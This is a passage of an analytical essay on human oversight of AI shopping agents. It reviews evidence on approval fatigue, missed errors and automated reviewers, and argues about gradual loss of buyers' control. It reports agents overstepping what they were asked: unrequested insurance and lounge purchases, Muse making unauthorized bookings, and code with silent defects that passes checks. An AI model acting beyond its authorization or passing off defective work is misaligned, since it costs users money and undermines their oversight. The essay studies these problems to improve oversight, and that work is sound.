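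Buyers in the 300-purchase example see less than one prompt a day, though, and attention partly recovers overnight. Vance and colleagues criticize laboratory studies for showing people unrealistically many warnings in one session. Habituation from shopping prompts alone should therefore develop more slowly than in those studies. But the approval gesture may already be automatic for someone who unlocks a phone with their face many times a day.

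### Rare errors

People also miss things because they seldom appear. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and study it with tasks such as looking for weapons in pictures of luggage. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of images or fewer. Radiologists and airport screeners show the same effect, so training doesn't remove it.

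People may miss rare targets because they get used to answering "nothing there" and begin to answer too quickly, or because their minds wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared searches with targets in 10% and 50% of trials among 60 members of the public. They attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering.

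If the effect carries over to shopping, buyers will become worse at catching errors as agents improve, but they can still end up with fewer wrong purchases. Suppose one agent gets half of 300 carts wrong and the buyer misses 10% of the errors, while another gets 1% wrong and the buyer misses 40%. The buyer ends up with 15 wrong purchases from the first agent and about one from the second. The confirmation step stops 135 wrong purchases with the first agent and about two with the second, although the buyer answers 300 prompts in both cases.

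The comparison with luggage has limits. When a cart holds one pair of shoes, the buyer has to remember the request and compare it with one line of text, with no clutter to search. The low-prevalence effect is probably more relevant to a grocery order with forty items.

### Work that looks finished

A third cause is over-reliance, in which people accept a machine's output because it seems complete and plausible. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people who knew some Python to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning that it passed the automatic checks but violated a written requirement. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

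Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, they still rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

An obvious failure seemed to make participants more attentive only briefly. When a silent defect came immediately after a task whose checks had failed, participants resolved 12 of 24. When one correct task came in between, they resolved 1 of 11. However, those 11 tasks came from only six people, and overall, participants did about as well before a visible failure as after it.

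A payment screen could give the same false reassurance as the passed checks. A green tick beside "merchant verified" may be accurate without showing whether the shoes are red.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked people to have a web agent add a Hawaiian pizza to a restaurant order. Eight of nine attempts succeeded. In the ninth, the participant, who had also requested garlic puffs and fries, read in the agent's log that it had added three items and believed it, but the cart contained only two.

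The same researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with 12 people, participants found errors faster, but their overall accuracy hardly changed, and they were more confident when they missed an error. The test didn't involve shopping carts, but a clearer confirmation screen may also make buyers think they have checked more than they have.

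### Consent dialogs

Years of cookie banners and license agreements may also have trained people to press "accept". The field experiment *Trained to accept?* tested versions of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more the dialog resembled a software license agreement, the more blindly users accepted it. Polite wording and button labels that emphasized a free choice lowered acceptance, perhaps because they looked less like boilerplate.

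In an experiment with more than 80,000 visitors to a German website, people accepted more tracking when they could only say yes or no than when they chose item by item (*(Un)informed Consent*, 2019). *Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025) found that people accepted all cookies more than half the time even when the banner didn't steer them, and that hiding an option behind extra clicks strongly shifted choices toward whatever was easier to reach.

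These experiments measure how often people accept cookies, not how often they miss errors, and a person who accepts cookies may simply not mind them. A purchase differs from a cookie prompt because it costs money and the buyer started it to get something they wanted. The lesson about layout applies best to checkout. If "Pay" takes one tap and "Change something" takes four, some buyers will pay for carts they had doubts about.

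### What users of a coding agent approve

The largest body of data on people supervising AI agents comes from programming. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally required the user's approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* quotes an early Anthropic figure that users approved 93% of requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* puts the figure at 97% by August 2026.

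Anthropic argues that a 97% approval rate suggests many users click without reviewing, but acknowledges that most of the commands are probably safe. As the 300-purchase example shows, the approval rate can't establish whether users review what they approve. If 3% of commands were bad and users refused all of those and only those, they would also approve 97%.

Anthropic's experiment is much better evidence. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm. Partway through each coding session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. An automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

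The rate may be higher in real work, because the testers used a test environment and had no projects of their own to protect, although they knew they were being evaluated. The decline within sessions could also partly reflect differences between testers. Unless Anthropic randomized when the dangerous command appeared, people who approve quickly may have reached their fiftieth request before seeing it. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish the comparison, since it was making the automated reviewer the default. Even so, these objections are unlikely to fully explain a rate as low as 13.6%.

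Experienced users approve fewer actions individually. According to jc-aiwiki's notes on an earlier Anthropic study, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 or more did so in over 40%. The rate of user interruptions also rose, from 5% to about 9%. This looks more like a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in than like people giving up. Anthropic's text, reproduced in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), interprets the shift as trust growing gradually, but adds that some users may just be changing a default they never liked.

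In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews under time pressure. A company would be misreading these approvals if it took them as a sign of growing trust and gave the agent more freedom.

### From commands to carts

Shoppers should mostly be better placed than developers to review confirmation prompts. Developers may face dozens or hundreds of requests a day, each interrupting a task. A shopping prompt comes at the end of a task and shows the item the buyer asked for. Most people can also check the color of a pair of shoes, whereas judging a command takes expertise. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners resolved 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers resolved 57%.

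Anthropic's own data suggest that how often users refuse depends on what they are asked to approve. Claude Code users refused only 3% of individual permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. Rejecting a plan often means asking for a better one, so the 39% isn't a detection rate. It does show that the same people who approve almost every command will push back on a proposed outcome, and a cart is more like a plan than a command.

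Developers do have checks that many shoppers lack. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that they also set limits in advance, planned with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the results afterward. A developer who carelessly approves a command can therefore still catch the problem an hour later. Shoppers usually can't review a purchase until the parcel arrives, when they have to return it to undo the mistake.

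The 13.6% figure is therefore a poor predictor of how a buyer will behave when looking at a $300 coat. It may be a better predictor for the fortieth household order of the month, when the buyer wants to get through the prompts and cares little about any one item.

### The closest evidence from shopping

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Two of those seven were purchases, $12 of travel insurance and a $25 airport lounge pass. Of the 34 participants who had to approve or reject every action, 12 (35%) allowed the insurance and 11 (32%) allowed the lounge pass.

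These participants allowed 94% of the requested actions and about a third of the unrequested purchases. They were distinguishing between the two, so they weren't rubber-stamping in the strict sense. Some may have approved insurance deliberately because they decided it was a good idea. The money was imaginary. Unrequested actions also made up 39% of the total, which gave participants more reason to stay alert than a buyer whose agent errs 2% of the time.

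*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) included a mock shop that slipped an extra item into the cart. When people shopped for themselves, 70% noticed and removed it. When people watched a recording of OpenAI's Operator agent shopping, all of them ended up without the extra item, but Operator avoids this trick without help, so we can't infer much about whether the viewers would have caught it. The 70% figure is also rough, because the whole experiment had only 22 participants. The researchers observed that people watching the agent focused on the path it had chosen and became less aware of manipulation elsewhere on the page.

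*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) studied the situation closest to an agent's checkout. In the experiment, 48 people supervised a simulated agent that worked through a shopping list and, in most trials, made an error, such as failing to replace an item that was out of stock. Checking partway through the task, instead of only once at the end, shortened the shopping tasks by 17%, or about 48 seconds. The experiment measured how long people took to reach a correct result, not how many wrong carts they would have accepted. Many participants considered shopping too trivial to need frequent checks, although agents often failed at it.

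No published study appears to have measured how often buyers detect wrong carts at an agent's checkout. The available detection rates range from 14% for dangerous commands to 70% for an extra item in a person's own cart, but neither figure comes from people approving a cart that an agent had filled.

### An experiment with planted carts

The missing experiment would be expensive but not complicated:

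1. Buyers use an agent for ordinary shopping over several months, spend their own money and keep what they buy.
2. The researchers save each request in the buyer's own words.
3. In a random 2% of purchases, software changes one visible detail of the cart, such as the color, the size, the quantity or a price that should be under a limit.
4. If the buyer approves a changed cart, the software cancels that order before payment and buys the item the buyer originally requested.
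5. At the end, the researchers show buyers the changed carts they approved and ask whether they had overlooked the change or accepted it.

Buyers would consent beforehand to a study in which some orders might contain changes. The researchers would wait until the end to ask questions, because telling a buyer about one missed error would make them look harder for the next. They need the final question to tell whether a buyer overlooked the blue shoes or decided that blue was fine, although buyers may not reliably remember a routine purchase after a few months.

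The experiment would have to be large because errors are rare. If the true detection rate were about 50%, researchers would need roughly 385 changed carts to estimate it to within five percentage points. If 2% of carts were changed, that would take about 19,200 purchases, for example 640 buyers making 30 each. The real number would be higher, because carts approved by the same person aren't independent.

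Two comparison groups would make the result much more useful. One would receive wrong carts 20% of the time, to test whether people miss more errors when errors are rare. The other would fill their own carts without an agent, and the researchers would then make the same changes to those carts. Without this second group, the study couldn't show whether people who buy through an agent are less careful than ordinary online shoppers, who also sometimes order the wrong size.

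A company with real customers could get a rough estimate of the detection rate sooner by counting the carts that buyers refuse as wrong and the purchases they later return because the agent misunderstood the request. If buyers refused three carts and returned two purchases for these reasons, the detection rate would be at most 60%, assuming the company had classified the reasons correctly. The true rate would be lower because some people keep a wrong purchase or never notice the mistake.

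### What helps at a single prompt

The simplest remedy for habituation is to change how the prompt looks. Vance and colleagues varied their warnings with a symbol, a red background, or an animation that made the warning jiggle or grow. People's attention fell more slowly, and in the field experiment, they still heeded the changing warnings at a high rate after three weeks. BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018) puts the improvement at 20%. Varying the prompt takes almost none of the buyer's time. However, buyers learn to recognize their wallet's genuine payment screen, and a screen that keeps changing may be easier for a thief to imitate. The experiments didn't cover this drawback.

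A changing screen attracts attention but doesn't tell the buyer what to look for. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested the content of the prompt instead. Each of 80 volunteers saw one of four screens and made 12 decisions about an agent's work in email, documents and purchasing. Half of the requested actions violated the user's instructions.

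| What the screen showed | Wrong requests approved | Right requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organized around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

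Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts, including their own original instruction. Organizing the facts better seemed to add a little, but with 20 people per screen, the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. The results support putting the buyer's request next to the cart, at least when the buyer reads both.

In the 300-purchase example, moving from the simplest screen to the best one would catch about two more of the six wrong carts over a year. It would also take an extra 85 minutes and lead the buyer to refuse about 17 more correct carts. None of these experiments measured abandoned purchases, and those refusals are the closest available figure. In practice, there would probably be fewer extra catches and refusals, because participants in the experiments saw a bad request half the time and had good reason to be suspicious.

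If a wrong purchase costs a buyer $15 in postage and trouble, the detailed screen saves about 9 cents per purchase. The extra reading also costs about 9 cents if the buyer values their time at $20 an hour, not counting any correct purchases lost. The detailed screen may not be worth it for cheap, returnable goods, but it easily would be for a $990 concert ticket with no refund.

Interrupting people helps, but they still often miss signs of trouble. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people did tasks with an agent that an attacker had compromised. They noticed something odd in 8.6% of cases with a notice at the start, and in 25% with an alert that stopped their work.

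A forced delay has weaker support. In the programming experiment, people spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, but some of the extra time presumably went into fixing the defect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that making people respond more slowly in searches for rare targets didn't improve detection. A buyer who must wait five seconds before the "Pay" button works can look at something else meanwhile, and over 300 purchases the waiting adds up to 25 minutes.

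An active choice requires the buyer to do something that depends on the cart's contents, such as tapping the color they want before the payment button appears. The evidence that this helps is indirect. Machuletz and Böhme (2019), in *Multiple Purposes, Multiple Problems*, found that people who saw a highlighted default button in a cookie dialog accepted more uses of their data, remembered their choice less accurately and regretted it more often. Removing the default from a payment screen would have little downside. Asking for the color again adds a tap, and a buyer who gets the same question with every order may learn to answer it automatically.

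Another possible remedy comes from research on how people search for rare targets. Of the seven methods researchers tried, the only one that raised detection was to give people short bursts of searches in which targets were common and they learned whether they had answered correctly. This also produced more false alarms. A wallet could occasionally show buyers a few practice carts with planted errors, but many would find that irritating, and some would presumably switch it off.

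Medical screening often relies on a second reader instead. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that adding planted test images did no better than having two people examine each scan. In a checkout, software could be the second reader and flag a blue pair when the buyer had asked for red. Anthropic's automated reviewer caught far more dangerous commands than people did, but it was looking for actions that would harm almost anyone, while a blue pair is wrong only if the buyer wanted another color.

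## Does growing delegation remove the buyer's control?

If software catches wrong carts more reliably than a distracted buyer does, a company has a good reason to stop asking the buyer. Over thousands of purchases, that could leave people with little say in what their money buys, even if nobody steals from them or breaks a rule. The argument for this worry has six steps:

1. People will delegate more of their purchases to agents.
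2. Buyers stop paying attention to frequent prompts, or switch them off.
3. Agents' providers and merchants earn more when buyers see fewer prompts.
4. Standing authority, such as a monthly budget, therefore replaces approval of each purchase.
5. Buyers seldom review a standing authority after granting it.
6. Buyers' own judgment therefore shapes less of what they buy.

A similar shift has already happened in programming, where Claude Code now uses an automated reviewer by default. The experiments on attention suggest that buyers would also grow careless with repetitive orders. Whether shopping changes in the same way depends on how much people delegate to agents and what companies gain by not asking buyers to confirm.

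### What people say and what they do

Agents still make only 0.4% of online purchases, according to an estimate Mastercard cited. Some agent purchases may go uncounted, because only 23% of merchants can tell AI-driven traffic from human traffic, according to Visa.

The best evidence of fast growth comes from Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched on 8 September 2026. Six weeks later, Meta's chief executive said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up a Muse agent and that a quarter of them used it daily (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). He also said that shopping was the most common use, with an average purchase of over $200. In the first week, Meta had to work with Stripe to raise credit limits because people were spending more than either company had expected.

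These figures don't include the number of purchases, so nobody can compare them with Mastercard's 0.4%. Mastercard's numbers suggested that people were trying agents on cheap things, but with an average of $200, Muse's users evidently weren't. Travel bookings may account for part of the difference.

Surveys, however, suggest that most consumers are unwilling to let AI pay for them. Three days after Muse's launch, Sataua (2026), in *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out*, wrote that most consumers did not trust AI enough to let it spend their money. In November, Signicat, a Norwegian company that sells digital identity checks, published a survey of 4,050 adults in nine European countries who held an account and had applied for a financial product in the previous year. According to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, in *歐洲最新調查* (2026), 65% welcomed AI's help with product research or forms, but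 69% would not accept an AI paying for them. Only 19% would trust it with small purchases, and 8% with large ones. Asked about control, 39% wanted to keep the final approval of payments and 32% wanted a way to interrupt or overrule the agent. Sandle (2026), in *Consumers want AI to help them shop*, likewise writes that people accept advice from AI but won't yet give it control of their money.

Signicat recommends linking every agent to a verified human and keeping a record of consent, which is close to what it sells. Most other sponsors have a similar commercial interest. *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk* (Bacudo, 2026) covers a survey by SEON, a fraud-prevention firm. *Many Consumers Say ‘No Thanks’ to Agent-Based Payments* (Digital Transactions, 2026) covers one by Riskified, also a fraud-prevention firm. *Half of consumers mistrust AI agents with card details* (Salivio,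 2026) reports on research by the payment processor Ecommpay. The largest survey came from the consulting firm Accenture. Chain Store Age describes its sample, and Blockport's *74% Trust AI to Shop, 9% Allow Fully Autonomous Purchases* gives the payment results.

| Sponsor | Who answered | Attitude to agents that pay |
|---|---|---|
| SEON | 2,026 US adults | 50% were uncomfortable with an agent using their card, even for a purchase they had requested |
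| Riskified | 2,000 people in the US and UK | 55% were not comfortable with agents buying for them |
| Ecommpay | Shoppers in five European countries | 21.3% would allow no spending, 44.3% only up to £100 or €100, and 6% a single purchase above £500 or €500 |
| Accenture | 25,590 people in 16 countries | 32% would let an agent choose within limits and then approve the payment themselves; 9% would let it buy without approval |

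Survey answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. Hale (2026), in *Report claims most of us now trust a personal AI agent*, reports that 74% of respondents to Accenture's survey would trust a personal agent over their best friend, but only 9% would let one complete a purchase alone. Visa found that 23% of US consumers trusted generative AI to handle payments, rising to 61% when Visa secured the transaction. PYMNTS's *Visa and Mastercard Put Tokens in Charge of AI Commerce* cites research with the payment company Worldpay in which 45% were comfortable with agents completing purchases, while 95% had at least one concern about them.

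These numbers also don't establish a trend, because the surveys sampled different populations. An earlier Riskified survey of more than 5,000 people around the world found 70% at least somewhat comfortable with agents buying for them. The next survey found 55% uncomfortable, but it sampled only Americans and Britons.

The surveys disagree about which purchases people are most willing to delegate. Ecommpay found the most interest in everyday purchases, with 38.1% willing to delegate buying clothes and shoes and 35.2% everyday items such as groceries. Sopra Steria's *Agentic AI could assist €310 billion worth of European e-commerce transactions* (2026) found that 45% of 8,400 Europeans would delegate buying electronics, but only 16% groceries or healthcare. The difference matters because a household that delegates its grocery shopping will see far more confirmation prompts than one that delegates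 buying a laptop every four years.

Muse's quick start is compatible with surveys in which most people are reluctant to delegate purchases. Its ten million users are only about 3% of the people in the United States and Canada. Muse also asks before each purchase, which is the step people in the surveys say they want to keep, so its users are delegating the shopping but still approving what they buy.

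Buyers may become willing to drop the approval later. Webster (2026), in *Who Really Wants an AI Personal Assistant?*, argues from PYMNTS data that experience with AI predicts who will hand over control first. If experience causes the willingness, each satisfied Muse user makes fewer prompts more likely. But the willingness could also come first, with people who like delegating being the first to try an agent. Differences by age don't settle which explanation is right, because discomfort doesn't rise steadily with age. In SEON's survey, 47% of Gen Z, 34% of Millennials and 65% of Baby Boomers were uncomfortable with an agent using their card.

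### Who earns more when nobody asks

Muse is free for most users, but Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale. Meta will therefore earn no fee on a cart the buyer doesn't approve. With a hypothetical 3% fee, it would lose $6 on each unapproved $200 cart, whether the buyer had caught a mistake or had just been interrupted.

It is much less clear how many sales a confirmation prompt prevents. Stripe says its Link wallet gives businesses higher conversion rates, but it gives no figures in its announcement for Muse. The benefit presumably comes from saved payment details, since Link still asks the buyer to approve. ChatGPT's Instant Checkout sold poorly, but its sales don't show whether confirmation prompts were a cause. There is an incentive to remove prompts, but nobody has shown that it is large.

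Companies also have reasons to keep asking buyers to confirm purchases. A merchant often pays for returns and chargebacks. According to Meta (2026), Link gives Muse's users protections that include no-fee returns and a return guarantee on eligible purchases. Whoever pays for those returns loses money when Muse buys the wrong thing. These protections shift only some of the cost away from the buyer, because Stripe's *Consumer Terms of Service* make the buyer, not Stripe, responsible for purchases in general.

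Confirmation is also a selling point for now. Forrester's *Consumers Aren’t Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents* describes a critical gap between what vendors promise their agents will do and what consumers will allow. A company that dropped the prompt too early could lose customers, and a few reports of agents acting without permission would increase that risk. PYMNTS's *Meta Staffers Say Muse AI Agent Made Unauthorized Booking* (2026) reports that Meta's own employees complained of actions they had never requested. As people get used to agents, a promise to ask every time will probably attract fewer customers, while the fee on each sale will stay the same.

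### From single purchases to budgets

Stripe has announced its move to standing authority. When it launched Link's wallet for agents, buyers had to review every spending request before the agent received a card or token. Hill wrote in *Giving agents the ability to pay* that Stripe planned to let people set spending limits and choose when an agent could act without further approval. According to Link's product page, *Give your agent a wallet you control*, buyers can now either confirm every payment or set a budget once and let the agent spend within it.

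Muse uses the same wallet, but the buyer still approves the total for each purchase in the chat. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) reports that Meta requires this approval even if the buyer has already connected the store and saved a payment method. At shops that don't accept Link, Stripe issues a single-use card limited to the approved purchase. A standing request to look for a gift can stay open for days, but it gives Muse permission only to search, not to pay.

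The trend toward delegation is fairly clear. OpenAI also expects its users to delegate purchases entirely, and Amazon already buys automatically at a target price. But these options exist alongside confirmation prompts, and no company has published how many buyers choose to delegate.

Buyers could also lose influence even if every confirmation prompt remains. Stripe's description of Muse mentions approval of the transaction total, but GeekRadar points out that the total can be correct even when the shoe size is wrong. If prompts are reduced to a total and an approval button, a buyer may confirm 300 purchases a year and judge little except the price.

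The claim that buyers seldom review a standing authority has the least direct support. Link's *Privacy Center* says buyers can disconnect an agent at any time, and Muse shows its users a full record of what it has done and plans to do, but having these tools doesn't mean buyers use them. Similarly, many people have kept paying for a gym for months after their last visit.

Spending under a shopping budget is easier to notice than a gym membership in one way and harder in another. The gym charges the same amount each month and sends nothing to remind the member. An agent's purchases arrive in boxes, and a box of the wrong coffee is hard to overlook. But the payments go to many shops in varying amounts, so they are harder to check on a bank statement than the gym's single line.

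Expiry dates would force at least some review. Under Mastercard's Verifiable Intent draft, a buyer's conditions last no more than 30 days, so continuous permission requires at least 12 approvals a year. Buyers could also give these approvals without thinking, particularly if the screen only asks whether to continue. A screen that first listed last month's purchases would give them something to judge.

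### When a prompt is worth the buyer's time

Asking about every purchase isn't the ideal against which to measure any of this, because attention costs something. With *e* and *d* again standing for the error rate and the detection rate, let *L* be the loss a buyer avoids by refusing a wrong cart, and *c* the cost of answering the prompt. A prompt is worth its cost when

e × d × L > c, or equivalently L > c / (e × d).

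Suppose an answer costs the buyer 25 cents, which is 45 seconds at $20 an hour. The threshold then depends on the agent and on the buyer's attention:

| Wrong carts | Detection rate | Avoidable loss above which to ask |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 80% | About $16 |
| 2% | 20% | $62.50 |
| 0.5% | 80% | $62.50 |
| 0.5% | 20% | $250 |

The loss here is what a wrong purchase costs the buyer after any return, rather than the price. A $200 coat with free returns may cost the buyer only $5 in time and trouble if it is the wrong one, so a prompt isn't worth it. A $30 shirt that the shop won't take back is worth a prompt if the buyer catches 80% of errors. Link's no-fee returns therefore compensate buyers and also reduce the number of purchases worth a prompt. The formula leaves out good purchases that buyers refuse by mistake, and counting them would raise all of these thresholds.

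If the prompt can't be improved, a buyer who catches only 20% of errors should see fewer prompts, because each one achieves less. But the detection rate depends partly on the screen, and a company that designed a bad screen could cite the poor results as grounds for removing it. If putting the buyer's request next to the cart raised detection from 20% to 80%, the threshold for prompting would fall from $62.50 to about $16, and many more purchases would warrant a prompt.

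Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Meta executives worried that people would approve requests by habit if Muse asked about every small action. Muse therefore asks about sensitive actions and goes ahead with lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorized. A separate system called Sentinel decides whether to allow an action, block it or send it to the user. Purchases are among the actions that need approval, but Meta could sort purchases by risk in the same way and let Muse make lower-risk ones that the user has already authorized.

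Selective prompting could work well. Suppose software flags 30 of the 300 carts prepared each year by the agent that gets six wrong, and those 30 include three of the errors. Then 10% of the flagged carts are wrong, so a prompt is worthwhile for any avoidable loss above about $3. Only 1.1% of the other 270 carts are wrong, which raises the threshold to about $28.

Buyers could also pay better attention if they get fewer prompts. A buyer who reviews all 300 carts and catches 20% of the errors stops 1.2 errors a year. A buyer who reviews only the 30 flagged carts and catches 80% of the errors among them stops 2.4, with a tenth of the effort. The 80% is an assumption, but people tend to find a larger share of targets when targets are common. So the finding that buyers pay less attention to frequent prompts doesn't lead directly to standing authority over everything, as the six-step argument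 claims it does.

The hard part is choosing the 30 carts. An agent that has lost track of the buyer's wide feet won't flag the cart, and neither will software that checks only the price and the merchant. A reviewer that compares the cart with the buyer's original words has a better chance of catching the mistake. It also matters who sets the threshold, because a provider that earns a fee on each sale loses money on prompts that the buyer would find worthwhile. The buyer should at least be able to see the rule and change it.

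### Purchases too small to ask about

With a threshold of $16, most everyday orders go through without a prompt. As long as the agent's mistakes are unrelated, prompting for each of these orders isn't worthwhile, even when there are many of them. Suppose an agent makes 240 small purchases a year and gets 2% of them wrong, and each mistake costs the buyer $10. The buyer loses about $48 a year. Prompting for every order, with 80% detection, would prevent about $38 of that loss but take $60 worth of the buyer's attention.

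When mistakes are related, however, a good summary is worth far more than a confirmation prompt. If the agent wrongly concludes that the buyer prefers a certain brand and pays $3 more for it every week, the buyer loses $156 a year. No single order comes near the threshold, but the buyer only has to notice the mistake once to end it. Reading a monthly list for two minutes takes time worth about $8 a year, at the same value of time, and a buyer who spots the brand on the first list saves more than $140.

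An attacker could also exploit a fixed threshold. Twenty orders of $15 each would cost $300 without triggering a request for confirmation. A running total closes most of this gap because the wallet could ask for a review whenever unreviewed spending reaches, say, $100. AP2's budget constraint already requires somebody to keep such a total, but the protocol uses it to refuse payments, not to start a review.

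### Judgment without a tap

Even if prompts disappear and nobody reads the summaries, buyers' judgment may still shape what they buy as much as before. Code can enforce a spending limit without anyone's attention, which a confirmation screen cannot do. A $100 cap stops a $101 payment on the thousandth purchase just as it did on the first, even while the buyer is asleep.

Setting conditions in advance can also take more judgment than tapping to approve a purchase. Someone who spends ten minutes listing shops they trust, products they want and a monthly maximum has thought harder about their shopping than someone who approves 25 carts that month while riding the bus. If control were measured by the number of approvals, the second person would have more of it, which seems wrong. This argument is strongest when the conditions express what the buyer cares about, and weaker for wishes such as "close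 to the main stage", which AP2's constraints can't capture.

An agent that knows its buyer might account for some of those wishes. Meta says Muse remembers details a person mentioned only once, including friends' dietary restrictions when the person is planning a dinner party. A host who quickly approves a grocery order may forget that one guest is allergic to nuts, while the agent may remember. In that case, delegation brings the order closer to what the host really wants. Defenders of delegation can fairly say that control means getting what one would choose on reflection, and that a hurried click isn't a very good way to get it.

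That defense depends on the agent having learned the buyer's preferences. Much of an agent's information about its buyer comes from past purchases, and if the agent picked those and the buyer merely kept them, they may reflect the agent's tendencies more than the buyer's taste. In Kireyev's hotel tests, changing the model moved the average price by $146 a night on identical tasks.

Researchers could test the defense by having the agents of a few hundred buyers carry out the same vague request, such as "a good winter coat", and then swapping the models behind the agents. The buyers' preferences still govern the result if the coats vary mostly with the buyer. But if the coats vary mostly with the model, the sixth step of the argument is largely correct, even when the buyers are satisfied.

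### What sellers learn

Sellers learn what to make from what people buy. When a buyer refuses a cart or returns an item, the shop loses money and has a reason to change something. Sellers would still get this feedback if buyers stopped confirming purchases, and free returns would strengthen it, because people send back more of what they dislike when they don't have to pay to do so.

However, returns provide less information than choices do. A buyer returns shoes that don't fit but keeps headphones without knowing that a cheaper pair was better. Shops may also see less of what buyers do before a sale. Meta is working with Shopify and Walmart on a standard called the Personal Agent Protocol, under which consumers' agents would deal with businesses' agents instead of navigating websites. A shop would see the agent's questions, but not which shoes a person looked at for a minute but didn't buy.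 Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, expects uneven adoption among businesses wary of giving up their customer relationships.

A small group of careful buyers might protect everyone else. If one user in twenty reads the monthly list and leaves an agent that overpays, the provider has a reason to fix the agent for everyone. Markets have long relied on such buyers, since most shoppers don't compare every price. But this protection requires the provider to treat careful and careless buyers alike. A personal agent can detect which users read the list, so its provider could, in principle, serve those users better. Nothing suggests that any company does this, though outside testers could check for it with planted accounts.

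### The link to gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the much larger claim that AI could erode human influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, with no sudden takeover, until people can no longer regain it. In their view, economies have served people fairly well because people steer them through explicit choices, such as boycotts and strikes, and because economies depend on people's labor and spending. In the United States, labor receives about 60% of GDP, and consumer spending amounts to about 70%.

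Kulveit and colleagues use coffee as an example. People in rich countries can reliably buy it because farmers, shippers and baristas do the necessary work, mostly for their own benefit, and because coffee drinkers have money, which they mainly earn by doing useful work themselves. If AI replaces that work, people lose their wages, and producers have less reason to make things that people want. Kulveit and colleagues therefore attribute most of the economic danger to lost income. They mention delegated consumer choices only briefly, and note that individual humans still make most economic decisions.

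If the argument about shopping agents is right, buyers could also lose control without losing wages. A household could earn and spend as much as before while its purchases revealed less about what its members like. Coffee roasters would still compete for its money, but by trying to be the agent's pick. According to Chain Store Age, Accenture already advises brands to prepare for this by making product claims that machines can read and verify and by being visible where agents compare products.

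Delegating purchases to agents might improve the coffee. Accenture expects loyalty to depend on performance and reliable delivery once agents compare the offers, so an attractive bag would count for less. In experiments, however, agents also favored the first offer they received and paid more when a claim was worded differently. Roasters that knew this would invest in fast replies and well-phrased claims. Agents account for only 0.4% of online purchases, so hardly any producer has reason to do so yet.

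Even if all six steps held, they would fall well short of what Kulveit and colleagues fear. The authors distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off but AI systems control a growing share of resources and decisions, from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs. Shopping agents would take over some decisions, but the money would still belong to the buyers. As long as people decide how much to spend and on what, the agent chooses between roasters and the household decides whether to drink coffee at all. A wealthy family whose housekeeper did all the shopping a century ago had not lost its economic power. (The housekeeper, admittedly, didn't usually collect a fee from the grocer.)

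*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The shopping argument doesn't need that assumption, because agents no better than today's would be enough to remove buyers' control if many more people used them and stopped checking the purchases. That outcome is easier to reach than those in the gradual scenarios, but also much less catastrophic.

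The reassurance that buyers still set goals and budgets holds only while they actually do. Meta presents Muse as an agent that suggests ideas without waiting for a request. It can turn a saved Instagram recipe video into a grocery list and propose a menu for a dinner party. If the agent suggests the party, plans the menu and orders the food, the buyer has approved the goal rather than set it. Every question about carts then also applies to the goal, including whether the buyer would have noticed a bad one.
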